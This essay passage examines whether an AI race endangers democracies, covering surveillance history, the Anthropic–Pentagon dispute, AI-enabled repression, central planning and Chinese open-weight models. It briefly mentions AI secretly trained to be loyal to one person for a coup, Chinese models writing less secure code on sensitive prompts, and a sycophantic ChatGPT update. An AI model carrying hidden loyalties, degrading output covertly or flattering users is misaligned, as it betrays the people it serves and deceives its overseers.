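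Open weights have a drawback for Beijing as well. China cannot take back a model once a foreign hospital has downloaded it, so sharing models earns goodwill but little leverage. Beijing would gain more influence by building the data centres that run the models, but it would need chips that are in short supply at home.

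## Does the race erode civil liberties in democracies?

The entente strategy assumes that democratic governments, having built AI to counter rivals, will not use it against their own citizens. If they did, winning the race would protect democracy from foreign control but weaken it at home. Governments have misused earlier technology against their citizens. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court after the company refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance of Americans.

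### How rivalry can weaken liberty at home

The most familiar danger is that agencies turn tools built for use against foreigners on their own citizens. From 1945 to 1975, under a programme called SHAMROCK, American telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams. The National Security Agency, which exists to spy on foreign powers, searched the messages it collected for the names of civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. According to a court opinion released in 2023, the FBI had wrongly searched a database of foreign intelligence more than 278,000 times. The people it searched for included some arrested at racial justice protests and suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

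Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue in *Tyranny Comes Home* (2018) that governments keep using at home the methods they developed abroad, because agencies that work abroad acquire equipment and trained people that they can also use domestically. AI makes this easier because a model that sorts intercepted Chinese messages can sort American ones without modification.

AI can also replace people who might refuse an unlawful order. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces waiting for them did not open fire. Suppose that a crackdown needs $n$ units to cooperate, and each refuses independently with probability $p$. The chance that they all obey is

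$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a crackdown needs 50 units and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 8 percent. If obedient AI does the work of all but three units, that chance rises to 86 percent. Soldiers watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent, and a crackdown could survive a few refusals. But copies of one AI model are more alike than soldiers are, and would probably all obey or all refuse. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup might be a better safeguard than a conscript army, while one trained simply to obey would be no safeguard. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that someone might also secretly train a military AI system to be loyal to one person.

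Rivalry gives governments a reason to keep such systems secret and exempt them from ordinary rules. Congress exposed SHAMROCK only after it had run for 30 years. The European Union's AI Act, one of the strictest AI laws in any democracy, does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because disclosing what an intelligence agency can read would help its targets, but secrecy also prevents citizens from challenging programmes they do not know about.

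Finally, companies and politicians use the need to beat China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors unless they could innovate in facial recognition. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws made a similar argument, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. The argument has some force against a rule that would delay frontier models, but very little against a limit on police use of facial recognition, which would not slow the training of those models.

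### The garrison state

In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted that constant fear of war would make "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society, displacing business people and politicians, whose skill was bargaining. Bombers had put civilians in as much danger as soldiers, so rulers could demand that everyone serve. Lasswell expected these rulers to make work compulsory, manage opinion with propaganda, and replace contested elections with plebiscites while keeping the language of democracy. He thought this outcome probable but hoped that supporters of democracy could prevent it.

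The United States was then a rival of the Soviet Union for more than 40 years without becoming a garrison state. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg explains why in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). Americans distrusted central power, the Constitution gave opponents of a stronger state many chances to block it, and taxpayers and businesses had their own reasons to resist. Congress never put President Truman's plan for universal military training into effect, and conscription ended in 1973. Resistance to higher taxes held down defence budgets. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies and largely gave up trying to direct the rest of industry. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win by leaving it with a stronger economy than the Soviet Union's.

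His explanation is mainly about taxes, conscription and industry. During the same decades, the government dismissed employees for suspected disloyalty, and the FBI infiltrated and sabotaged lawful political groups. A country can therefore avoid Lasswell's garrison state and still treat dissenters badly.

Friedberg's restraints worked largely because the government needed money and young men, and had to ask Congress and the public for both. AI weakens that check. Private investors have paid for most of the data centres and models, so an agency can use its existing budget to rent them, and software that reads messages needs no conscripts. The distrust of central power survives, but it has not stopped the Trump administration from taking a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel.

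Companies' ability to refuse to sell to the government may be one restraint that has grown stronger, because the government relies on private companies for frontier AI even more than it relied on them for aircraft. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how effective such a refusal is.

### Amodei's rule

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears could misuse advanced AI to seize or entrench power, placing the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies with advanced AI second. He compares these democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. He argues that they should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

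He applies the rule to four uses. He considers two of them, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, entirely illegitimate. The other two, fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy, could help a democracy defend itself, so he would allow them with great care and strong safeguards.

**Surveillance.** Amodei gives the example of a government that records every public conversation. He thinks this would probably be constitutional in the United States. Such surveillance used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe the recordings and work out most citizens' attitudes and loyalties.

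A rough calculation shows how far the cost of monitoring public speech has fallen. If 340 million Americans each talk in public for 10 minutes a day, they produce about 57 million hours of speech daily. Listening to it all would take about 7 million people working eight-hour days. If software transcribes speech for 4 cents an hour and a cheap model processes the transcripts for 10 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text), the whole job would cost about $850 million a year, less than 1 percent of what the United States spends on intelligence. The microphones would cost much more, although many people already carry one in their phone.

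Amodei may be too pessimistic about the law. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI needed a warrant to record a man talking in a public telephone booth. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Baltimore's police had probably violated the Constitution by filming most of the city from aircraft, because the footage let them track people's movements for weeks without a warrant. A court might well treat mass recording of speech the same way. The bigger gap in legal protection is for data that the government buys. American agencies already buy people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A bill to stop this passed the House in 2024 but not the Senate. The government could argue that using AI to analyse those records is lawful.

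The rule is also unclear about how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance. Searching a city's cameras for a kidnapped child requires the same system as searching them for everyone who attended a protest. Intelligence agencies that monitor foreigners inevitably collect messages from citizens who write to those foreigners. Amodei's red line covers only domestic surveillance, so it does not settle whether the United States may read the messages of everyone in an allied democracy.

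Amodei's ban covers mass propaganda at home, but his earlier essay proposed using AI to win over the citizens of autocracies. A democracy could do both if the two audiences stayed separate, but online they mix. A 1948 law long kept American broadcasts for foreigners away from American audiences, but Congress relaxed it in 2012. A democracy's foreign campaigns can also resemble those of its adversaries. A Reuters investigation found in 2024 that the US military had secretly used fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese Covid vaccine in the Philippines, in an effort to counter China's influence there.

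Amodei thinks autonomous weapons would probably be essential to defending Taiwan. His main fear about them is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. But a drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its link to the pilot is useful because it does not need a person. The rule does not specify how many people must approve an attack, or whether that number should fall if China removes people from its own weapons.

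AI could advise a government on strategic decisions, as what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". A president could ask it how to deter a blockade of Taiwan and then how to get round a hostile Congress. Only the first question is about defence, but the model, the user and perhaps the secrecy would be the same for both. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might help oversee the most powerful systems. Such oversight would be more useful here than the rule itself, because a judge or congressional committee with access to the records could see what the president had asked.

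The rule's main weakness is that democracies already resemble autocracies in many harmless ways, such as having armies and spies, so it needs a separate account of which resemblances matter. Amodei's worry about fingers on the button provides a better test, which is whether a use of AI reduces the number of people and institutions able to stop an abuse of power. This test can apply to all four cases, but it doesn't settle how much military speed a democracy should give up for an extra check.

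### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The fullest public account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon (which the administration now calls the Department of War) began using a version of Claude for national security work in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". While those terms were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

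In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

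According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026), the Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI in either way but needed permission for every lawful purpose. Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the two categories had large grey areas and that negotiating individual cases was unworkable. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, likewise argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This objection is serious because Anthropic is unelected and a commander should not have to call a company during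 a battle.

A government with that objection could have bought from another company. Instead, on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Claude as essential to national security and forcing the company to supply it without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

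In a four-page memo that was the government's main written justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and complained of the company's hostility in the press. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. She also noted that on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. By April officials were talking to Anthropic about using its Mythos model. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand.

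A different court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. He reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on regulation.

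| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25 |

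The majority was right that a supplier keeps some influence over a product that needs regular replacement. But this is true of every AI developer, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion, not a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

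The D.C. Circuit's earlier handling of the case also shows how a conflict can weaken oversight. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the public's interest in whether a company can object to mass surveillance without being punished. Civil liberties groups, 149 former judges, and employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

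The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20 Morse argued that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). At the start of December the second designation was still in force, and the ruling against the first could also face a long appeal.

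Anthropic has a financial interest in winning, and its usage terms gave it no technical means of stopping the military from breaking them. Its refusal also did not deprive the military of AI for long. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he shared Anthropic's red lines. A contract protects citizens only while the company insists on it and the government cannot find a more accommodating supplier. A statute would bind every supplier and agency. It would also answer the Pentagon's best objection, because elected legislators would have set the limits.

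### What AI has done for repression

The best evidence that AI helps governments control their populations comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched Chinese government contracts for facial recognition with records of local protests. After unrest, local authorities bought more of the technology. To test whether it reduced unrest, they used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is unrelated to politics. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

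The companies that won these contracts also developed more software, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which in turn made repression easier. This is evidence against the view that autocracy will hold back China's AI industry. But it doesn't show that international rivalry causes repression, because the local authorities were responding to protests at home.

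*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. Their institutions tended to get worse at the same time. The purchases may not have caused the decline, since a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy the technology.

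Newer systems can analyse text as well as recognise faces. *The Party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that China is developing language models to monitor public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, and is using AI in its police, courts and prisons. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted help drafting a proposal for a system to warn police about the travel of Uyghurs and others considered high risk. These reports show what officials want and what developers are building, but provide much less evidence of how well the systems work. Nobody has yet published a study of language models as careful as the one on facial recognition.

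There is less evidence from established democracies, and little of it involves China. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to search tens of thousands of foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of students who appeared to support Hamas. That plan arose from American politics and the war in Gaza. It suggests that governments will find domestic uses for AI whether or not they are racing anyone, which weakens the civil-liberties argument against racing and is a further reason to limit those uses by law.

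### Would losing be worse for liberty?

Many supporters of a democratic lead accept that AI could harm liberty at home but think falling behind an AI-equipped autocracy would harm it more. A democracy that abuses its power still has courts, newspapers and elections. Anthropic could sue the government and win at least one of its cases, while a Chinese company that publicly refused to help with surveillance would have no comparable protection. Citizens under a foreign power's control would probably lose their courts, newspapers and elections all at once.

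The strength of this argument depends on how much racing changes each risk, as well as how bad the outcomes are. Suppose that a foreign-imposed dictatorship and a home-grown one would be equally bad, and that racing cut the chance of the first from 3 percent to 1 percent but raised the chance of the second from 2 percent to 5 percent. The country would then be less likely to stay free. If racing raised the second risk only to 3 percent, it would make the country safer. Nobody can estimate these numbers confidently, but a foreign conqueror of the United States would have to overcome its nuclear weapons, unlike a domestic group seizing power.

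American law has contained such dangers before. After a Senate committee exposed the intelligence agencies' abuses in 1975 and 1976, Congress created a special court to approve national security wiretaps. In 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. But in both cases the abuse had lasted for more than a decade before the public learned of it. AI may leave the public less time to discover abuse, particularly if it makes citizens less valuable to the state as workers and soldiers and so weakens their bargaining power.

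A democracy could adopt most protections against these dangers without giving up its lead. A ban on using AI to analyse purchased location data about Americans would not delay the next frontier model, and neither would letting congressional investigators see how the military uses its models. Training military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders would take some work, but it would also make the systems harder for a mutinous officer to misuse. Autonomous weapons are the hardest case. Requiring several people to approve every strike would make it harder for a small group to seize power with a drone army, but the military could lose a battle if the enemy jammed the radios used to give approval.

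## Does AI weaken the economic advantage of market democracies?

The entente strategy depends on market democracies keeping the economic strengths behind their present lead. Their firms can act on knowledge that no government office has, and their inventors can expect to keep much of what they earn. Voters, courts and journalists expose mistakes that officials would prefer to hide. Their governments need productive people to tax, so they have reason to educate citizens and leave them fairly free. AI could weaken all of these strengths, for instance by making central planning more effective or workers less necessary.

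### Markets with and without democracy

A country can get many of the benefits of markets without holding free elections. South Korea and Taiwan industrialised under authoritarian governments. China began to grow quickly after 1978, when it let farmers and firms sell more of their output at market prices, while the same party stayed in power. If AI made markets less useful, China would therefore lose some of its strength too.

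Democracy seems to raise incomes, though slowly. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years. One likely reason is that a democratic government finds it harder to ruin a successful company. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant from listing its shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The wider crackdown that followed reduced the value of Chinese technology companies by more than $1 trillion. American companies can also come into conflict with their government, as Anthropic did, but they can challenge it in court.

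### Hayek's knowledge argument

Friedrich Hayek made the classic case against central planning in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied that no board could have that information, because much of it is what particular people know about their own circumstances, such as which lorry is about to drive home half empty.

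Hayek's example was tin. If a mine floods and tin becomes scarce, the price rises, and a canning company on another continent moves some of its products into glass jars. The company knows nothing about the mine, only that tin now costs more. A planner would have to find out which of thousands of users could switch, how soon and at what cost, and the answers would be out of date before the plan was ready. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), which reconstructs Hayek's argument, lists reaction time as a separate problem from collecting the facts. It also points out that prices work this way only where there are competition and property rights.

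### Central control with better information

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI could weaken Hayek's case in two ways. First, it turns local knowledge into something a head office can own, by digitising records, learning skills from recordings of experts at work and finding patterns no person would notice. A shopkeeper once knew best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now work this out from its sales data. Second, AI can take in far more information at once than any group of managers.

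Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a model of a company with a headquarters and many local managers, such as a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has a good reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from them if she fell out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens that incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the cafés. If the manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, local ownership works better. If headquarters can acquire it, central ownership is certain to work better when

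$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of cafés and $K$ is the number that headquarters has the capacity to manage closely. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by $\lambda$, and $\alpha$ is the share of that effort's value that she could realise without headquarters. With invented values of 100 cafés and an $\alpha$ of 0.1, the condition becomes much easier to meet as $K$ rises:

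| Cafés that headquarters can manage closely | Coordination must multiply the value of effort by more than |
|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

Retailers began to centralise long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff chose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

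### What a planner still would not know

Walmart is a large planned organisation inside a market. Its head office learns what lorries and land are worth from prices that other buyers and sellers set, and its customers can shop elsewhere when it plans badly. A government that owned every firm would have no such prices to use, however good its computers were. Goldfarb's reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, accepts much of the model but questions whether it supports conclusions about command economies.

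A planner also depends on honest reports. Soviet factory managers hid what their plants could produce, because beating this year's target meant a higher one next year. AI could catch some of this by checking reports against electricity use or satellite images. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told an American diplomat in 2007 that he trusted electricity use, rail freight and bank lending more than official output figures. But once officials know which measures their superiors watch, they can manipulate those too.

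Some knowledge never gets into the data. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) tested this with films and found that people predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. A viewer may remember a director's earlier work or a friend's enthusiasm, but the system has this information only if the viewer reports it. An economy contains many similar facts, such as which machine is unreliable or which supplier is about to fail. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that rare cases and idiosyncratic tastes will be hard for AI to learn, but expect these to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

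Goldfarb thinks AI could just as easily decentralise decisions. In a franchise, headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers local routines. A restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it. Decentralised decisions would favour market democracies, provided that many people had access to capable models.

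AI would probably make central planning less wasteful than it was in the Soviet Union. That alone would not close the gap with market economies, because competing firms would use the same technology.

### The intelligence curse

If a company can copy what a worker knows, the worker also loses bargaining power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Brynjolfsson explains that people who control knowledge a company cannot do without can command higher pay and a voice in its decisions. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) extends this reasoning from companies to states.

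Most rich states get their revenue from taxing people's work, so they gain by building schools, keeping courts fair and letting people start businesses. A state that lives on oil has less reason to do any of this. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces workers to put every government in the same position as the oil state. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for rich countries to become as dependent on AI companies as those two countries are on oil.

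International rivalry could make the curse worse. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons once gave power to a small elite in chariots, and how cheaper iron later spread power more widely by arming whole populations. In the industrial age, free and educated citizens helped make a state rich and strong. If AI broke that connection, a government that taxed AI companies to support its people might fall behind one that spent the money on data centres.

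The comparison with oil gives some grounds for hope, because people in some oil states have fared much better than in others. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person and decades of rule by one autocrat. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, attribute generosity like Oman's to the ruler's fear of revolt. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its people have done very well. Drago and Laine also cite a study in which oil discoveries did political damage in other countries but not in fairly democratic ones.

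This suggests that the curse would be worst in autocracies, where people cannot vote for a share of the money. Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to break it. They doubt that rulers' fear of revolt would protect people without democracy, because AI could detect a rebellion early and drones could defeat it.

Governments usually own the oil and need few people to extract it, whereas AI revenue goes first to private companies that depend on customers. Voters can also demand government support even if they don't work. Social Security and Medicare, which mainly serve older Americans, account for about a third of the US federal budget, and politicians who threaten them tend to lose support. However, those pensioners paid taxes for decades, and AI keeps improving, whereas oil runs out.

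The prediction depends heavily on how much work AI takes over. Suppose, for example, that a schooling programme costs 1 unit and raises everyone's wages by 10 percent, and that the state taxes wages at 30 percent. The programme then pays for itself only if total wages exceed about 33 units.

| Situation | National income | Total wages | Extra tax from schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60 | 1.8 |
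| AI does most work, but people still do some essential tasks | 1,000 | 100 | 3.0 |
| AI does nearly everything | 1,000 | 20 | 0.6 |

In the second row, workers' share of income has fallen from 60 to 10 percent, but the state has more reason than before to educate them. The curse requires wages themselves to collapse. That could happen if AI and robots did almost every job more cheaply than people, as Drago and Laine assume they will. They cite modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet as automation nears completion, but later recover if machines still cannot do some tasks.

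Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone senior, and early evidence fits only this first stage. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13 percent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. AI has improved a great deal since both studies, so they provide little evidence about how far AI will replace workers.

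### Autocrats and their data

AI could also make autocracies govern worse. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) compare political systems to machines that adjust through feedback. Democratic leaders learn from elections, protests and a hostile press. Autocrats suppress those signals, so they may welcome software that seems to reveal what people think without the risk of asking them.

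Repression shapes the data that AI systems are trained on. If police arrest members of one group more often, a system trained on arrest records will direct more police to that group, and the new arrests will appear to confirm its predictions. A democracy can make the same mistake, but the people it harms can complain in public. If an autocracy also uses software to delete online complaints, its leaders lose one of their few sources of bad news. Farrell and colleagues expect such a system to reflect the leader's own prejudices back at him.

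Their best example is the online disease-reporting system that China built after the SARS outbreak of 2003. When Covid-19 appeared in late 2019, officials in Wuhan bypassed the system, punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept reporting no new cases until after important local political meetings. An algorithm could not have made up for the figures that officials refused to enter.

Later evidence supports parts of the argument. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to show that AI became worse at identifying posts to censor as repression increased, because frightened people stopped revealing their views. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and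 estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, within weeks of street protests. This suggests that its leaders still learned something from the protests that their monitoring had not led them to act on.

Newer AI brings the problem into government office work. Local governments in China began using DeepSeek's models in 2025, and one Shenzhen district introduced 70 "digital employees". An official who asks a censored model why a policy is unpopular may get a fluent but useless answer. The damage can extend to unrelated tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

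Democratic leaders can also surround themselves with flattering software. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily. Autocracies also get accurate feedback where the test is physical or commercial, since a faulty chip will fail whatever officials report. China can therefore misjudge its public and still build excellent cars and AI models. Farrell and colleagues make a good case that autocrats will govern badly with AI, but they give little reason to expect autocracies to fall behind in technology.

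### What a race could cost

A government that treats AI as a race may damage the economy that put it ahead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project succeeded partly because physicists knew roughly what they had to build. Japan's government tried to direct AI research through its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 and spent about $400 million on specialised computers for logical reasoning. Cheaper general-purpose machines overtook these computers, and the project ended in 1992 with little commercial result.

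China has had similar trouble recently. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. Local governments had encouraged data centre construction to show their support for AI, and many of the centres were in the wrong places or had the wrong equipment. In August 2025 the State Council nevertheless set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials who must meet such a target have a reason to count installations even if nobody finds them useful.

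Secrecy would slow the exchange of ideas among American laboratories. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and all eight of the paper's authors later left Google, several to found companies. If the military had classified the work, OpenAI might never have seen it, and the researchers might not have been free to leave. Protecting the most dangerous methods still justifies some of this slowdown, because Chinese companies can also read whatever American companies publish.

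A security programme would also tend to favour a few companies with clearances and government contracts. They would face less pressure to cut prices, and officials would hesitate to let one fail. Restrictions on foreigners would make it harder for AI laboratories to hire researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire from abroad. His stated reason was to protect American workers, but the fee hinders hiring by AI laboratories just as a security restriction would.

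AI also takes capital and electricity from other uses. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have produced perhaps half as much growth elsewhere. Private investors chose to make most of this investment and will bear much of the loss if they are wrong. If the government guaranteed the spending to beat China, taxpayers would bear that loss, and companies would have less reason to stop a bad project.

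Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that the United States got ahead through private competition, so it could stay ahead without a state programme. The image-recognition system that began the current boom in 2012 ran on two Nvidia chips made for video games. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they disagreed with their employer. Stanford's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China.

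This is a good argument against nationalising the laboratories, but it gives less assurance that governments will refrain from intervening under pressure. The Pentagon has already threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model. Public money also paid for much of the early research. And private competition exists outside democracies too. DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, competes fiercely with Alibaba, Moonshot and others.

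### American firms and cheap Chinese models

That competition now benefits American companies. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the previous year on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese models.

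| Company | Use of Chinese models |
|---|---|
| Airbnb | Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls |
| Anysphere | It built Composer 2, the main in-house model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model |
| DoorDash | It has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run |

Airbnb said publicly that it chose Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", according to the China Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*. As in Hayek's account of markets, an American firm used its own knowledge of its needs to choose the cheaper tool, and the savings stayed in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. The loss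 falls on American AI developers, who have to compete with free models while paying for the next generation of their own.

The chairmen think Chinese AI could repeat the pattern of Huawei, whose cheap equipment spread through rural American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment. They say that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. New licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A buyer who relies on regular free upgrades could then face a large bill.

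Dependence on Chinese models looks easier to reverse than dependence on Huawei was. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. But the chairmen are right that a renamed and modified model is much harder to trace than a phone mast. Cursor's users learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese model only after an independent developer identified the base model.

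Chinese developers may gain more from factories at home than from free downloads abroad. The commission that had proposed a Manhattan Project later warned of a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The commission argued that using AI across Chinese factories, logistics and robotics produces data that improves the models. The state's push for adoption may help by making local knowledge available to developers. Airbnb's use of Qwen gives Alibaba no comparable data, because the model runs on computers that Alibaba does not control.

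The chairmen's 12 recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) warned that curbing Chinese models would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but a general ban would indeed leave American firms paying more for AI than competitors abroad. A ban limited to power grids and federal systems would cost much less, and a good American alternative would give other firms a reason to switch voluntarily.

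## Can democracies slow down without losing their lead?

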